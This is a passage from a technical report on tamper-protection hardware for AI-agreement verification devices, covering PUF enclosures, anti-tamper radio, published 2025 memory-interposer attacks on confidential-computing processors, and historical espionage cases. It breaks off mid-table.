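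### The case against batteries

In a 2019 talk about the cover, Immler and colleagues complained that battery-backed designs have only enough power for crude measurements and are prone to a single point of failure on the circuit board. An ordinary alarm circuit triggers the erasure of an existing key, whereas a PUF enclosure produces the key only if the measurements are right.

They also argued that battery-backed security depends mostly on a "black-box model", in which the attacker doesn't know how the device works. They wanted designs that stay secure even if the attacker knows this, with secrecy only as an extra obstacle.

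Their own inspection of the cover shows that hiding the mesh layout may add little protection. An X-ray system made for finding faults in circuit boards showed the mesh clearly through a solid copper shield, in two and three dimensions. The images didn't reveal anything useful about the capacitances, at least with that equipment. A state may have better equipment, but it would need to measure minute variations across all 1,800 overlaps in a capacitor, and the errors would add up.

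Battery-backed enclosures have the major advantage of detecting and responding to an intrusion instantly, as *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* acknowledges, although it favours PUFs. An unplugged PUF enclosure can't react at all, so an attacker could work on it for months and be detected only if damage remained at the next start. Its designers therefore have to consider slow, careful attacks that an always-on alarm might interrupt.

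### Choosing how finely to measure

To turn a measurement into part of a key, the software divides the range of possible values into intervals, each of which represents one symbol. At enrolment, it stores a correction that moves each value to the centre of its interval, so noise is less likely to push a later reading into another interval. Narrower intervals provide more key material and make smaller amounts of damage detectable, but they also make noise more likely to change the key.

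If the values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and every interval has width *D*, each cell provides about

log₂(4.13 × σ / *D*) bits

of entropy, a measure of how hard the value is to guess. The 4.13 is √(2πe), which comes from the formula for the entropy of a normal distribution.

The B-TREPID envelope has a published spread (σ) of 6.25 fF between cells and a published noise level of 0.19 fF. The table compares two interval widths for 128 cells, assuming no disturbance other than noise and no error correction.

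| | *D* = 1.14 fF | *D* = 2.28 fF |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per cell | 4.5 bits | 3.5 bits |
| Entropy of all cells | 576 bits | 448 bits |
| Chance that noise changes the key at a given start | 29% | about 1 in 4 million |
| Change in a cell that can go unnoticed | up to 0.57 fF | up to 1.14 fF |

Doubling the width makes the device much more reliable, but it costs one bit per cell and lets twice as much damage go unnoticed.

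The same trade-off applies to temperature. At room temperature, Immler and colleagues could get 5.2 bits per cell from their cover with intervals of about 3.4 fF. They roughly doubled the interval width to allow for temperatures from −20 to +60 °C, which reduced the yield to 4.2 bits per cell.

They based this allowance on a representative group of cells, which drifted by less than about 1.7 fF after the software removed the average shift. Garb and colleagues reanalysed data from the cover and found much larger changes after this correction, mostly within about 9 fF but reaching about 20 fF at 60 °C. A change of just over 3 fF is enough to move a centred value into the next interval. A commercial product would therefore have to correct more errors or work in a narrower temperature range. Garb and colleagues also note that one HP module has to tolerate temperatures up to 100 °C, well beyond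 the range of these tests.

Ageing seems less serious. The 2019 team repeatedly exposed covers to 90 °C and high humidity, with drying at up to 110 °C. Most values returned to within about 0.4 fF of their starting points. The exceptions were in the cover's folded flaps, which the team had not fixed in place with resin.

### What drilling did to the cover

Immler and colleagues assumed that an attacker would make a hole at least 0.3 mm wide. Payment-industry rules imply about this size, and the researchers knew of no commercial mesh designed to detect anything smaller. They drilled several covers and, in two of the tests, tried to repair the damage. The table shows how many cells changed in value enough to alter the key, and the resulting loss of min-entropy, which measures how hard a value is to guess if the guesser tries the most likely one first.

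| Damage | Cells changed, out of 128 | Min-entropy lost |
|---|---|---|
| One 0.3 mm hole, no repair | 127 on one cover, 47 on another; at least 23 expected | at least 80 bits |
| One 5 mm hole, repaired | 18 | 62 bits |
| One 0.3 mm hole, repaired | 8 | about 28 bits |

An attacker who somehow obtained all the undamaged values would still have to guess the lost ones. Guessing 80 bits takes a great deal of computation, but 28 bits takes at most a few hundred million attempts, which is easy for a computer. Immler and colleagues accept that neither repaired hole made guessing infeasible.

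But they didn't extract a key and knew of no way to use the small hole to read the remaining values. They had also made the 5 mm test easier for the attacker by opening the chip's packaging before fitting the cover and by doing some of the repair from the inside. A separate check on the total capacitance of each capacitor would have raised an alarm in every test, including those with repairs.

But this check wasn't part of the key. If a repair leaves the key easy to guess, security depends on the device detecting and responding to the damage, much as in a battery-backed module. The team planned to investigate including the total capacitance in the key calculation.

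Immler and colleagues left several kinds of attack untested. They didn't try removing the cover, because they considered it impractical without severe damage, and they left the seam between cover and board to later work. They said they lacked the expertise to assess solvents and the tools to test repairs with material from another cover. They also hadn't yet randomised the mesh's layout, which IBM does, and they concluded that making repairs harder would take better materials.

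Their assumption about hole size may also be out of date. In 2019 they thought laser drilling was impractical. By 2022 Garb and colleagues accepted that lasers can make much smaller holes, which require other countermeasures, but argued that the thickness of the casing and resin would still keep an attacker away from the electronics.

The 0.3 mm limit follows industry practice, so these results are weak evidence of protection against a state that can develop its own tools. In their talk, Immler and colleagues called the cover "only a tiny step" towards enclosures without batteries.

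### Correcting noise without correcting damage

Even with well-chosen intervals, heat and noise will sometimes change a few cells, so the software has to correct errors. But it corrects them the same way whatever the cause. Suppose a designer allows for ten wrong cells to make the device reliable in hot weather. The software would then also correct the eight cells that changed after the small hole and its repair, and the damaged device would produce the right key.

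In *New Insights to Key Derivation for Tamper-Evident Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), Immler and Uppund use "tamper-sensitivity" to mean a scheme's ability to detect small damage. They express the smallest change a scheme reliably detects as a multiple of the noise, so that designers can compare enclosures. They also wanted key derivation to fail less than once in a million attempts.

The coating PUF's designers chose intervals that make every symbol equally likely. Since most values lie near the average, the middle intervals must be narrow and the outer ones very wide, so a cell in an outer interval can change a great deal before its symbol changes. Intervals of equal width avoid this problem, but they make some symbols more likely than others and therefore easier to guess.

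Immler and Uppund's solution was to correct only small errors. The software moves a value back if it has shifted to a neighbouring interval, but doesn't correct larger jumps. They got over 21% more secret bits than earlier schemes with equal-width intervals. They also found that some sophisticated error-correcting codes were worse at revealing damage than well-chosen intervals with no code.

Garb and colleagues used the wiretap channel, a model from communications theory in which a sender transmits to a receiver while an eavesdropper listens on a noisier line. The sender can add randomness when encoding a message so that the receiver can decode it but the eavesdropper learns almost nothing. In the enclosure, the undamaged device is the receiver and an attacker who has drilled a hole is the eavesdropper. The method works if drilling reliably causes more errors than heat and noise do.

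Their data suggest that it does, at least for an unrepaired hole. After correction for average shifts, heating the cover increased the standard deviation of its capacitance values by about 3 fF, while drilling increased it by about 11 fF. Drilling also concentrated the errors in the affected groups of cells. In simulations, Garb and colleagues' code achieved 100 bits of security for a 306-bit secret, so an attacker would still need on the order of 2^100 operations to guess it.

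*Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (Maringer and Hiller, 2025) gives calculated limits that apply to any code. In one practical scenario, 128-bit security requires at least 459 cells with three-bit values. The envelope and the 2019 cover have 128 cells each.

Maringer and Hiller also showed that 1,400 cells can provide 128-bit security if the attacker loses 18% of them, or 36% in a model where the attacker works with analogue values. An unrepaired 0.3 mm hole in the cover should destroy at least 23 of its 128 cells (18%), but the repaired hole destroyed only 6%.

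Part of the disagreement is about the helper data. Garb and colleagues accept some leakage from it because it's inside the enclosure and hard to reach. Maringer and Hiller assume the attacker may have it, and prove that earlier schemes can't reach the required security without leaking part of the secret through it. Their assumption is safer when a rival government has the device.

Designers could fit in more cells by making each one smaller. In the model that Immler and colleagues use, the random variation of a capacitor grows with the square root of its number of overlaps. Cutting a cell to a quarter of its size therefore halves its spread, so it yields one bit less. With the narrower intervals in the earlier example, 512 small cells would provide 3.5 bits each, or 1,792 bits, compared with 576 from the original 128. This assumes that the circuit can measure small cells with no more noise.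 Measuring four times as many cells one after another would take four times as long.

### Reacting while the device runs

Once the device has started, its secrets are in working memory in readable form, so the alarm has to be quick. The 2019 prototype takes 38.4 milliseconds to measure all 128 cells once. At start-up it reads each cell ten times to reduce noise, which takes 384 milliseconds. Immler and colleagues estimate that measuring more cells in parallel could cut a single scan to under 5 milliseconds. A faster, simpler check for cut or shorted tracks alternates with the full scans.

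The cover takes 38.4 milliseconds to check for damage. IBM's 4765 erases its most critical memory within microseconds of an alarm, but that figure excludes the time the module takes to detect damage, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, a slow scan gives an attacker more time before erasure begins. The cover's design also includes two continuous signals between the sensor circuit and the protected computer, so that an attacker can't simply interrupt the alarm.

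### Radio waves inside the case

A mesh has to surround everything it protects, which is difficult for a machine as large as a server. An anti-tamper radio instead uses antennas inside the existing case. It records how radio waves travel between them while the machine is in a trusted place, then keeps comparing new measurements with that reference and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

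Paul Staat and colleagues tested this on a complete, running 19-inch server in 2022. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 system could detect needles less than a millimetre thick. But the system used 7 GHz of radio spectrum, which could interfere with other equipment and break radio regulations.

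Shaygan Tabar and colleagues wanted to use much less spectrum. They tested a desktop computer with an added reconfigurable surface, a circuit board with 64 small reflectors that software can switch between two states. A robot inserted a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions in the lid. With the full 7 GHz, the system detected the needle at every position. With 20 MHz and a fixed surface setting, it missed the needle at 77% of positions at one frequency. A well-chosen setting reduced the misses, but in that experiment the system still missed the needle at many positions.

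The computer's own fan caused false alarms. The table shows results with 20 MHz of spectrum, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Setting of the surface | Fan during test | Fan when threshold was set | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Optimised for the fan | On | Off | 2% | 20% |
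| Optimised for the fan | On | On | 0% | 23% |

Optimising the surface almost cancelled the effect of the fan, but a system that misses a fifth of needles is a poor main defence for a verification device. The false-alarm rates of zero are also weak evidence, because Shaygan Tabar and colleagues set each threshold at the largest reading they saw without a needle, so there could be no false alarms in the same data. A device that checked itself every second would make more than 30 million checks a year, and a single false alarm could permanently erase its keys.

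The surface also makes the radio waves harder to predict, but this protects the enclosure only if the surface's setting stays secret. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues considered an attacker who transmits a signal to mask the needle's effect. When the attacker didn't know the setting, the system missed fewer than 10% of needles at the best frequencies.

In these experiments the needle went through ready-made holes, and the measuring instrument and the surface's controller were outside the case. A real system would have to fit both inside. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues left long-term changes in temperature, humidity and materials to future work. Like a conventional mesh, the radio would need a battery to monitor an unplugged machine.

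### A spinning mesh

Maringer and Hiller also mention tamper protection that uses mechanical properties, citing a 2022 proposal by Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann to spin the mesh quickly around the electronics. An accelerometer on the mesh triggers the alarm if the rotation slows. An attacker would have to work on a moving surface or stop it without setting off the alarm, so the tracks can be much coarser than in an ordinary mesh. Götte and Scheuermann built a proof of concept from commercial circuit boards and an automotive accelerometer.

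Simple parts could appeal to governments that don't trust each other's suppliers, because each could build or inspect the enclosure itself. But the motor has to keep running for as long as the device holds secrets, even during a power cut. A worn bearing would therefore be another way for the device to fail without any tampering.

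## Confidential computing on servers and AI chips

Most of the newer enclosures are still prototypes, but AI data centres already use processors that can send a remote party signed evidence of what software they are running. These processors have no tamper-responsive enclosure. In 2025, university researchers published three attacks on Intel and AMD server processors that needed equipment costing between about $50 and $1,000. Each attack let an attacker forge the evidence on at least one product.

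### What a trusted execution environment promises

A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program and its data from everything else on the machine, including software the machine's owner controls. The industry calls this confidential computing. Customers typically use it when they rent a server from a cloud company and don't want the company to see their data.

Intel sells two versions of confidential computing. SGX protects selected parts of a program, and TDX protects a whole virtual machine, one of the many simulated computers that a single server can run. AMD has offered protection for virtual machines since 2016, and its main version is now SEV-SNP. NVIDIA, whose graphics processors (GPUs) do much of the world's AI computing, added confidential computing to its Hopper generation in 2023.

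The main processor encrypts data before sending it to the server's memory modules and decrypts it when it comes back. Intel (2026) explains that its processors make the encryption key from a random secret fused into each chip and a second value that changes when the machine restarts. Software never has access to the key. Data inside the processor stays unencrypted, so the protected area ends at the edge of the chip.

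Encryption alone doesn't stop other software from interfering with a virtual machine's memory. Cloud companies manage virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read and change all of the machines' memory. AMD (2020) designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that the hypervisor is malicious. Under SEV-SNP, a protected virtual machine must always read back the last value it wrote to memory or receive an error.

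The customer checks all this through attestation, as with IBM's 4765. The processor's signing key comes from a secret in the chip. In a design NVIDIA offers to AI companies, a separate server releases an AI model's decryption key only after this check succeeds. A forged attestation could therefore get the model sent to an unprotected machine.

### The nearest thing to a verification device

Much like a cloud customer, a verifier in a rival country relies on signed statements from a machine in someone else's building. Several proposals for verification devices build on TEEs, partly because TEEs are already part of the AI hardware whose use a verifier would want to check.

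Some current uses of confidential computing resemble the relationship between prover and verifier. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI use its confidential computing to protect AI models that run on a customer's own premises, where the model's owner has to trust hardware that the customer holds. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version that lets AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres.

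The main difference is the owner's incentives. A cloud company that broke into its own servers to spy on customers would risk its business, while a government that wanted to break an AI agreement might think the risk worthwhile.

### The 2025 memory attacks

All three attacks target the connection between the processor and its memory modules, where data leaves the protected chip. Each team used an interposer, a small piece of hardware that sits between a memory module and its socket.

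The first, Battering RAM, came from Jesse De Meulemeester, David Oswald, Ingrid Verbauwhede and Jo Van Bulck. The Hacker News (2025) reports that their interposer cost $50, passed all trust checks at start-up, and could later corrupt encrypted memory or replace it with an old copy. It worked against SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that it also allowed false attestation on AMD machines.

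Less than a year earlier, members of the same group had broken AMD's protection with $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM bypassed the newer defences too.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University followed with WireTap, which reads the memory traffic without altering it. They extracted the key that an SGX machine uses for attestation within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a computer with no protection can use that key to pass as genuine SGX hardware.

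In late October, the same two universities announced TEE.fail, an attack that works on the faster DDR5 memory used in newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the team extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which a prover already does. According to an account quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack takes three minutes.

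| Attack | Products affected | Access | Equipment | Could attestation be forged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Physical, plus privileged software access | $50 | Yes, on AMD |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Physical | Under $1,000 | Yes |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; NVIDIA indirectly | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel and for NVIDIA GPUs |

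TEE.fail's effect on NVIDIA is the most relevant to AI verification. The team used stolen attestation keys to run AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs without any TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks. They didn't have to extract a key from the GPU, because NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell systems need a main processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and a false attestation for that processor also undermines the evidence about the GPU. A prover could use the same weakness to send false reports about its AI work.

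The equipment for all three attacks fits within the smallest budget on RAND's scale, a negligible cost for a state, although the figures exclude the researchers' labour and years of training.

### What the makers promise about physical attacks

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the results, but replied that they had never claimed their products would stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors, from the third generation of its Xeon server line to Xeon 6, and says these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning a fix, first for Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and later for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

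A threat model is a maker's list of the attacks its product should resist. The three companies draw the line in different places:

| Maker | Physical attacks included | Physical attacks excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Intel (2026) | Reading encrypted memory once, as after a restart; some alteration of memory, in one mode only | Watching memory as it changes; replacing it with an old copy |
| AMD (2020) | Analysing memory chips offline, as in a cold-boot attack | Attacking the memory connection while the machine runs |
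| NVIDIA (2025) | "Basic" attacks, including interposers | "Sophisticated" attacks |

In 2020, AMD said it excluded attacks on running memory because they are very complex and require a lot of local access and resources. They still require local access, but Battering RAM has made the claim about resources hard to defend. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a set of AMD slides by Singh, also lists attacks on the processor's voltage, a form of fault injection, as out of scope.

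AMD sometimes fixes problems that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that required physical access. The company released fixes for it in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update, whereas the memory encryption is built into the processor.

NVIDIA promised the most protection. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from August 2025, two months before TEE.fail, lists among the company's main goals preventing interposers from leaking data or code from DDR memory or from PCIe, the link between the main processor and the GPU. But it leaves the protection of the server's main memory to the processor's maker. NVIDIA's goal therefore depended on Intel and AMD stopping interposers on running memory, which neither had promised to do.

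### Why the encryption wasn't enough

The weakness comes from the type of encryption. If *k* is the key, *a* the memory address and *m* the data, the processor stores

*c* = *E*(*k*, *a*, *m*).

The encrypted result depends only on the data, its address and the key, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result until the key changes. An observer who can't read the data can still see when a value repeats at that address. Intel accepts that its encryption keeps data secret only from someone who sees the encrypted data once, not from someone who watches it change.

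NVIDIA avoided repeated ciphertext on its own link by adding a number that changes with every message. Nertney and Mandakolathur call such repetition "unacceptable" there because an attacker might learn something from it. The sender and receiver both track the number, so an old message fails the check if someone resends it.

Main memory is harder to protect this way because the processor must be able to read any part of it at any time, so it would need to keep a separate count for each part. If every 64-byte line of memory needed an 8-byte counter, for example, a server with a terabyte of memory would use 125 gigabytes for counters, and it would have to protect the counters too. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption on every write and resisted this type of attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that Intel has since discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

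On some processors, Intel offers a stronger mode that stores a check value of about 28 bits with each line of memory. If someone changes a line at random, the chance that it still passes is roughly 1 in 270 million. An attacker can still replay an old copy of a line, because the copy comes with its own valid check value. In 2016, Skorobogatov got around the iPhone's limit on PIN guesses in a similar way, by restoring old data.

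Programmers can reduce the leakage by mixing fresh random values into sensitive data each time they write it, which takes extra storage. This could help hide a few important keys, but it would add heavy overhead to a whole AI workload.

### What changed in 2026

The makers have not solved the memory problem on these processors. Intel described the limits of its protection in November 2025 and kept the same limits when it revised the description in April 2026. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now and proposes that organisations vouch for the machines they run. That may reassure a cloud customer, but in a verification agreement the organisation running the machine would be the prover.

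Two new attacks on AMD processors didn't need physical access. Tom's Hardware describes one of them, Fabricked, which could let a malicious cloud company read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. The attack succeeded every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists completed and planned fixes for what appears to be the same flaw.

The other attack may be harder to recover from. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, reports extracting a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors through software alone. It identifies this secret as the seed of the key that signs attestations. AMD ties each signing key to a firmware version so that customers can tell whether a processor has the latest fixes. Someone with the seed could sign attestations as an updated processor, whatever the machine was really running.

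NVIDIA's new Rubin generation includes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full rack that NVIDIA says is in full production. It places 72 GPUs, 36 of NVIDIA's own Vera processors and the connections between them in a single protected domain. This removes the dependence on Intel and AMD processors that TEE.fail exploited. None of the three 2025 attacks targeted the new design.

VentureBeat reports that Rubin encrypts every connection between its chips. That is an improvement on Hopper, which left traffic between GPUs unencrypted when several worked together. How well Rubin would resist an interposer also depends on whether repeated data looks different each time it is encrypted and whether the system detects old data, because the memory traffic in the 2025 attacks was encrypted too. On its current product page for confidential computing, NVIDIA makes no claim about physical attacks.

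A larger protected domain also complicates attestation. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single trusted system as a challenge. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which tried to reconstruct how NVIDIA's GPU protection operates, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A cloud customer can decide to trust NVIDIA anyway, but a government that suspects the company of helping a rival would want to examine the design for itself.

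### Servers without an enclosure

The teams behind the 2025 attacks didn't have to get past a mesh or an alarm. Server memory sits in sockets so that technicians can replace it, and the processor doesn't erase its keys when someone opens the case. An attacker would have to get through an IBM module's enclosure before tapping its memory, which the Cambridge group never managed on the 4758.

The 2025 results are therefore strong evidence that memory encryption can't replace a tamper-responsive enclosure when the attacker owns the building. They aren't evidence that such enclosures fail, since the systems attacked had none. They also don't show that adding an enclosure would be enough, since it wouldn't stop software attacks such as Fabricked.

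Enclosing an AI server would also be much harder than enclosing a plug-in card. A rack with 72 GPUs needs a lot of cooling, and technicians have to replace failed parts. The fan alone caused problems for the radio system that Shaygan Tabar and colleagues tested on a single desktop computer. A small enclosure around a separate verification device would be more practical, but it would leave the AI servers' memory as exposed as it was in 2025.

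## What governments are known to have done

Unlike the teams that tapped server memory in 2025, intelligence agencies don't publish their methods, so outsiders learn about them from leaks, defectors, arrests and files released decades later. In the best-documented cases, governments altered equipment before delivery, stole keys in transit to the device, or paid someone who already had access. No government in these cases got through a tamper-responsive enclosure.

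### Typewriters in the Moscow embassy

In 1983 the US learned that an ally had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at one of its embassies. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes the American response, Project GUNMAN. The NSA shipped about 11 tons of equipment home from the US embassy in Moscow and searched it with X-rays. On July 23, 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil in an electric typewriter. Further X-rays revealed a bug inside a metal bar that looked solid. The bug detected what the typist wrote and sent the text by radio to a Soviet listening post.

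Investigators found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three in Leningrad. The first had arrived in 1976. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs had the machines, and engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine.

The case shows how easily inspectors can miss a well-made implant, but it isn't evidence about enclosures because the typewriters had no tamper protection. In 1978 a technician examined typewriters at the embassy and X-rayed only the parts connected with power, assuming a bug would be there. The early bugs ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. Inspectors also found an antenna in the embassy's chimney that year and never worked out what it was for.

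The NSA X-rayed every piece of replacement equipment before shipment and kept records for later comparison. It used plastic bags that the Soviets couldn't copy, staples with microscopic markings, and light sensors that recorded when anyone opened a trailer. As far as the NSA knows, nobody interfered with the shipment. This is only mild evidence that the seals worked, because the Soviets may not have realised that the delivery was unusual.

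Seals also depend on people using them correctly. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a Navy ship and asked the custodian of its cipher keys how he stored them. The keys had come in a tamper-protected canister packed in plastic bags. The custodian said the bags were excellent for storing fish bait, and he had taken all the keys out of the canister at once.

### Crypto AG

In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) draws on a leaked CIA history to describe how the two agencies weakened the company's products so that they could read customers' messages. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Germans left the operation in the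 early 1990s, but the CIA continued it until 2018.

A better enclosure would not have helped the customers, since the weakness was part of the design. It could have made the weakness harder to find, because buyers also struggle to inspect a device that erases itself when opened.

The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of Crypto's Western connections and never bought from it. Other governments had warnings too. Documents released in the 1970s revealed correspondence between the company's founder and an NSA pioneer. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, who didn't know the equipment was rigged, but the operation continued for another 26 years.

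*Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel), found that the country's foreign intelligence service had reliable information about the scheme from autumn 1993. The service kept the scheme secret and collected technical details so that it could break the weak machines too. It withheld this from successive defence ministers for more than 25 years.

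The committee assumes that Switzerland never received weak machines, partly because its officials could check the equipment they bought and influence its design. It concludes that the Swiss government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers. Two rival governments that rely on the same verification device can't both follow this advice.

States still tamper with equipment before it reaches the buyer. In September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah exploded across Lebanon. Journalists reported that Israeli intelligence had supplied the pagers through front companies, with explosives already inside. Hezbollah handed them out even though it had good reason to suspect its suppliers. The aim was to kill and injure people, not to steal keys.

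### SIM keys in transit

Each SIM card holds a secret key, and the phone network needs a copy, so the card's manufacturer sends the network a file of keys for every batch. The Intercept (2015) published documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden showing that the British agency GCHQ, with NSA support, was collecting these files. Companies often sent them by email or file transfer with weak encryption, and occasionally with none. In a two-week trial in early 2010, GCHQ got 85,000 keys by searching six email addresses.

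The documents also describe an operation against Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards. GCHQ planted malware on several of the company's computers, and one slide reads, "believe we have their entire network".

Six days after the story appeared, Gemalto (2015) replied that an operation had "probably happened" but had reached only its office networks, which didn't store SIM keys. It also said it had never supplied four of the twelve networks on GCHQ's list, including the Somali one from which the agency reportedly took 300,000 keys. These points make a mass theft from Gemalto itself less likely, though the company had only a few days to investigate a five-year-old intrusion by two of the world's most capable agencies. Gemalto's reply doesn't cast much doubt on the wider theft, since GCHQ was intercepting keys from many companies.

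GCHQ's automated system got nothing from Pakistani networks, even though they were priority targets. The agency thought the networks might have adopted a safer way to transfer keys, and Gemalto confirmed that its Pakistani customers had used its secure system. This is a rare internal record of a security measure defeating at least one of an intelligence agency's methods.

According to Gemalto, the spies targeted key transfers partly because it is extremely difficult to attack large numbers of SIM cards remotely, one by one. This is plausible, but it is mostly about scale. GCHQ wanted hundreds of thousands of keys, and opening individual cards to get them would have been impractical even if each one had cost only $100. A prover may need only one key, so the difficulty of attacking devices in bulk would not protect a verifier.

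### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in October 1967 and offered to sell secrets. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) recounts that he brought a key list, which gave the next month's settings for one of the Navy's cipher machines. He later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. When his ex-wife reported him to the FBI, the first agent to interview her doubted her story and filed it away. The FBI arrested him in May 1985.

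Smith (1997) writes in *Ultra and the Walker Case* that the Walker spy ring let the Soviets read the U.S. Navy's secure messages from 1967 to 1984. A KGB defector said the Soviets deciphered over a million messages, although many were probably months old by then. Walker maintained that he had mostly supplied old key lists, but few commentators are likely to believe him.

Smith thinks the ciphers were probably secure against codebreaking. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website about historical equipment, says the KL-7, one of the compromised machines, could resist Soviet codebreakers even if they knew how it worked. But the keys Walker sold the Soviets let them read messages without breaking the cipher.

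Crypto Museum's *KL-47* describes a device about the size of a cigarette packet that the KGB gave Walker to trace the wiring of a cipher machine's rotors. He received it within three weeks of starting to spy, and Joseph Helmich, a US Army spy, was carrying an identical one when he was caught. The KGB had probably built a small stock of these readers and needed only people with access to the machines. A state can therefore combine recruiting insiders with attacking hardware.

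Schneier, in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, quotes a thesis in which Laura Heath, a US Army major, asks why the Navy's system was "so completely defenseless against one rogue sailor". Smith blames a failure to follow NSA procedures for handling keys and established procedures for vetting staff. Nobody pursued the signs of trouble far enough, either. From the early 1970s Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, noticed that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't have, but he had no proof. Investigators preferred other explanations, such as careless talk in public places. Replacing cipher systems across the whole Navy would have been enormously expensive, and the NSA, which had approved the systems, may have been reluctant to suspect them.

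After Walker's arrest, engineers paid more attention to protecting keys on their way to a device. *Tamper Resistance* gives their goal as "to reduce the street value of key material to zero", with containers that either keep a thief from getting the key or show that someone has taken it. Maneki reports that Walker's spy ring and the typewriter bugs together led the NSA to expand its work on tamper protection.

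### Captured equipment

Governments have also obtained cipher equipment by seizing the ship or aircraft that carried it. In January 1968 North Korea captured the US spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 cipher machine and its manuals on board. According to USNI News, North Korea sent an aircraft to Moscow within two days with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship. Earlier that month Walker had sold the Soviets a key list for the same type of machine. With both the machine and the keys, Moscow could read American naval messages until the US replaced the system.

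On April 1, 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy the classified equipment and documents by hand. A US damage assessment that later became public found that they had not destroyed everything. Automatic zeroization exists for situations like this, in which people have only minutes and other urgent tasks to handle.

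In both cases the US knew at once that it had lost the equipment and could start changing its keys. A verifier would get no such warning, because the prover would hold the device from the beginning and the key inside would still be in use.

### Work on chips and phones

Other Snowden documents, published in March 2015, give the most direct public evidence of intelligence-agency research on secure chips. They concern an annual CIA-sponsored conference where researchers presented work on extracting encryption keys from Apple's processors. A 2010 presentation covered the vulnerability of TPM chips to power analysis. The documents don't show whether the work on Apple's processors succeeded.

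This leaves little doubt that agencies were trying to extract keys from hardware. It doesn't show that they were far ahead of everyone else, since Tarnovsky publicly described breaking a shielded TPM in the same year. None of these chips had an enclosure around it.

In 2016, investigators already held the locked iPhone 5c they wanted to get into. The FBI dropped its legal action against Apple in late March, after an outside contractor unlocked the phone. A US senator later put the price at $900,000, and in 2021 journalists reported that the contractor had used software flaws. The FBI's director had said publicly that restoring old data to the phone didn't work, but Skorobogatov's method of doing this needed only cheap parts.

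The FBI is a police force, and the NSA may well have had better methods that it didn't want to reveal in a criminal case. Still, the episode shows that a government body with money, time pressure and physical possession of a device can overlook a method that one academic demonstrates within months.

### Do enclosures deter states?

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, said that cryptography is "typically bypassed, not penetrated". The cases above fit this well, but they don't by themselves show that tamper-responsive enclosures work so well that states avoid them.

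Most of these cases can't support that conclusion, because there was no enclosure to avoid. The typewriters were ordinary office machines, the SIM keys were in files, and Walker photographed or copied documents. Taking keys from an unencrypted email doesn't show how an agency would handle an IBM module.

Attackers also tend to choose the easiest route. Smith calls recruiting an insider the easiest way to read secure communications, and GCHQ could collect keys without leaving its own offices. These choices suggest that physical attacks were slower, riskier or less productive. Such attacks may still have been possible, and a state might turn to them if the other side had closed the easier routes.

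The other explanation is that governments do break enclosures and nobody hears about it. Secrecy on this scale is certainly possible:

| Operation | Began | Became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
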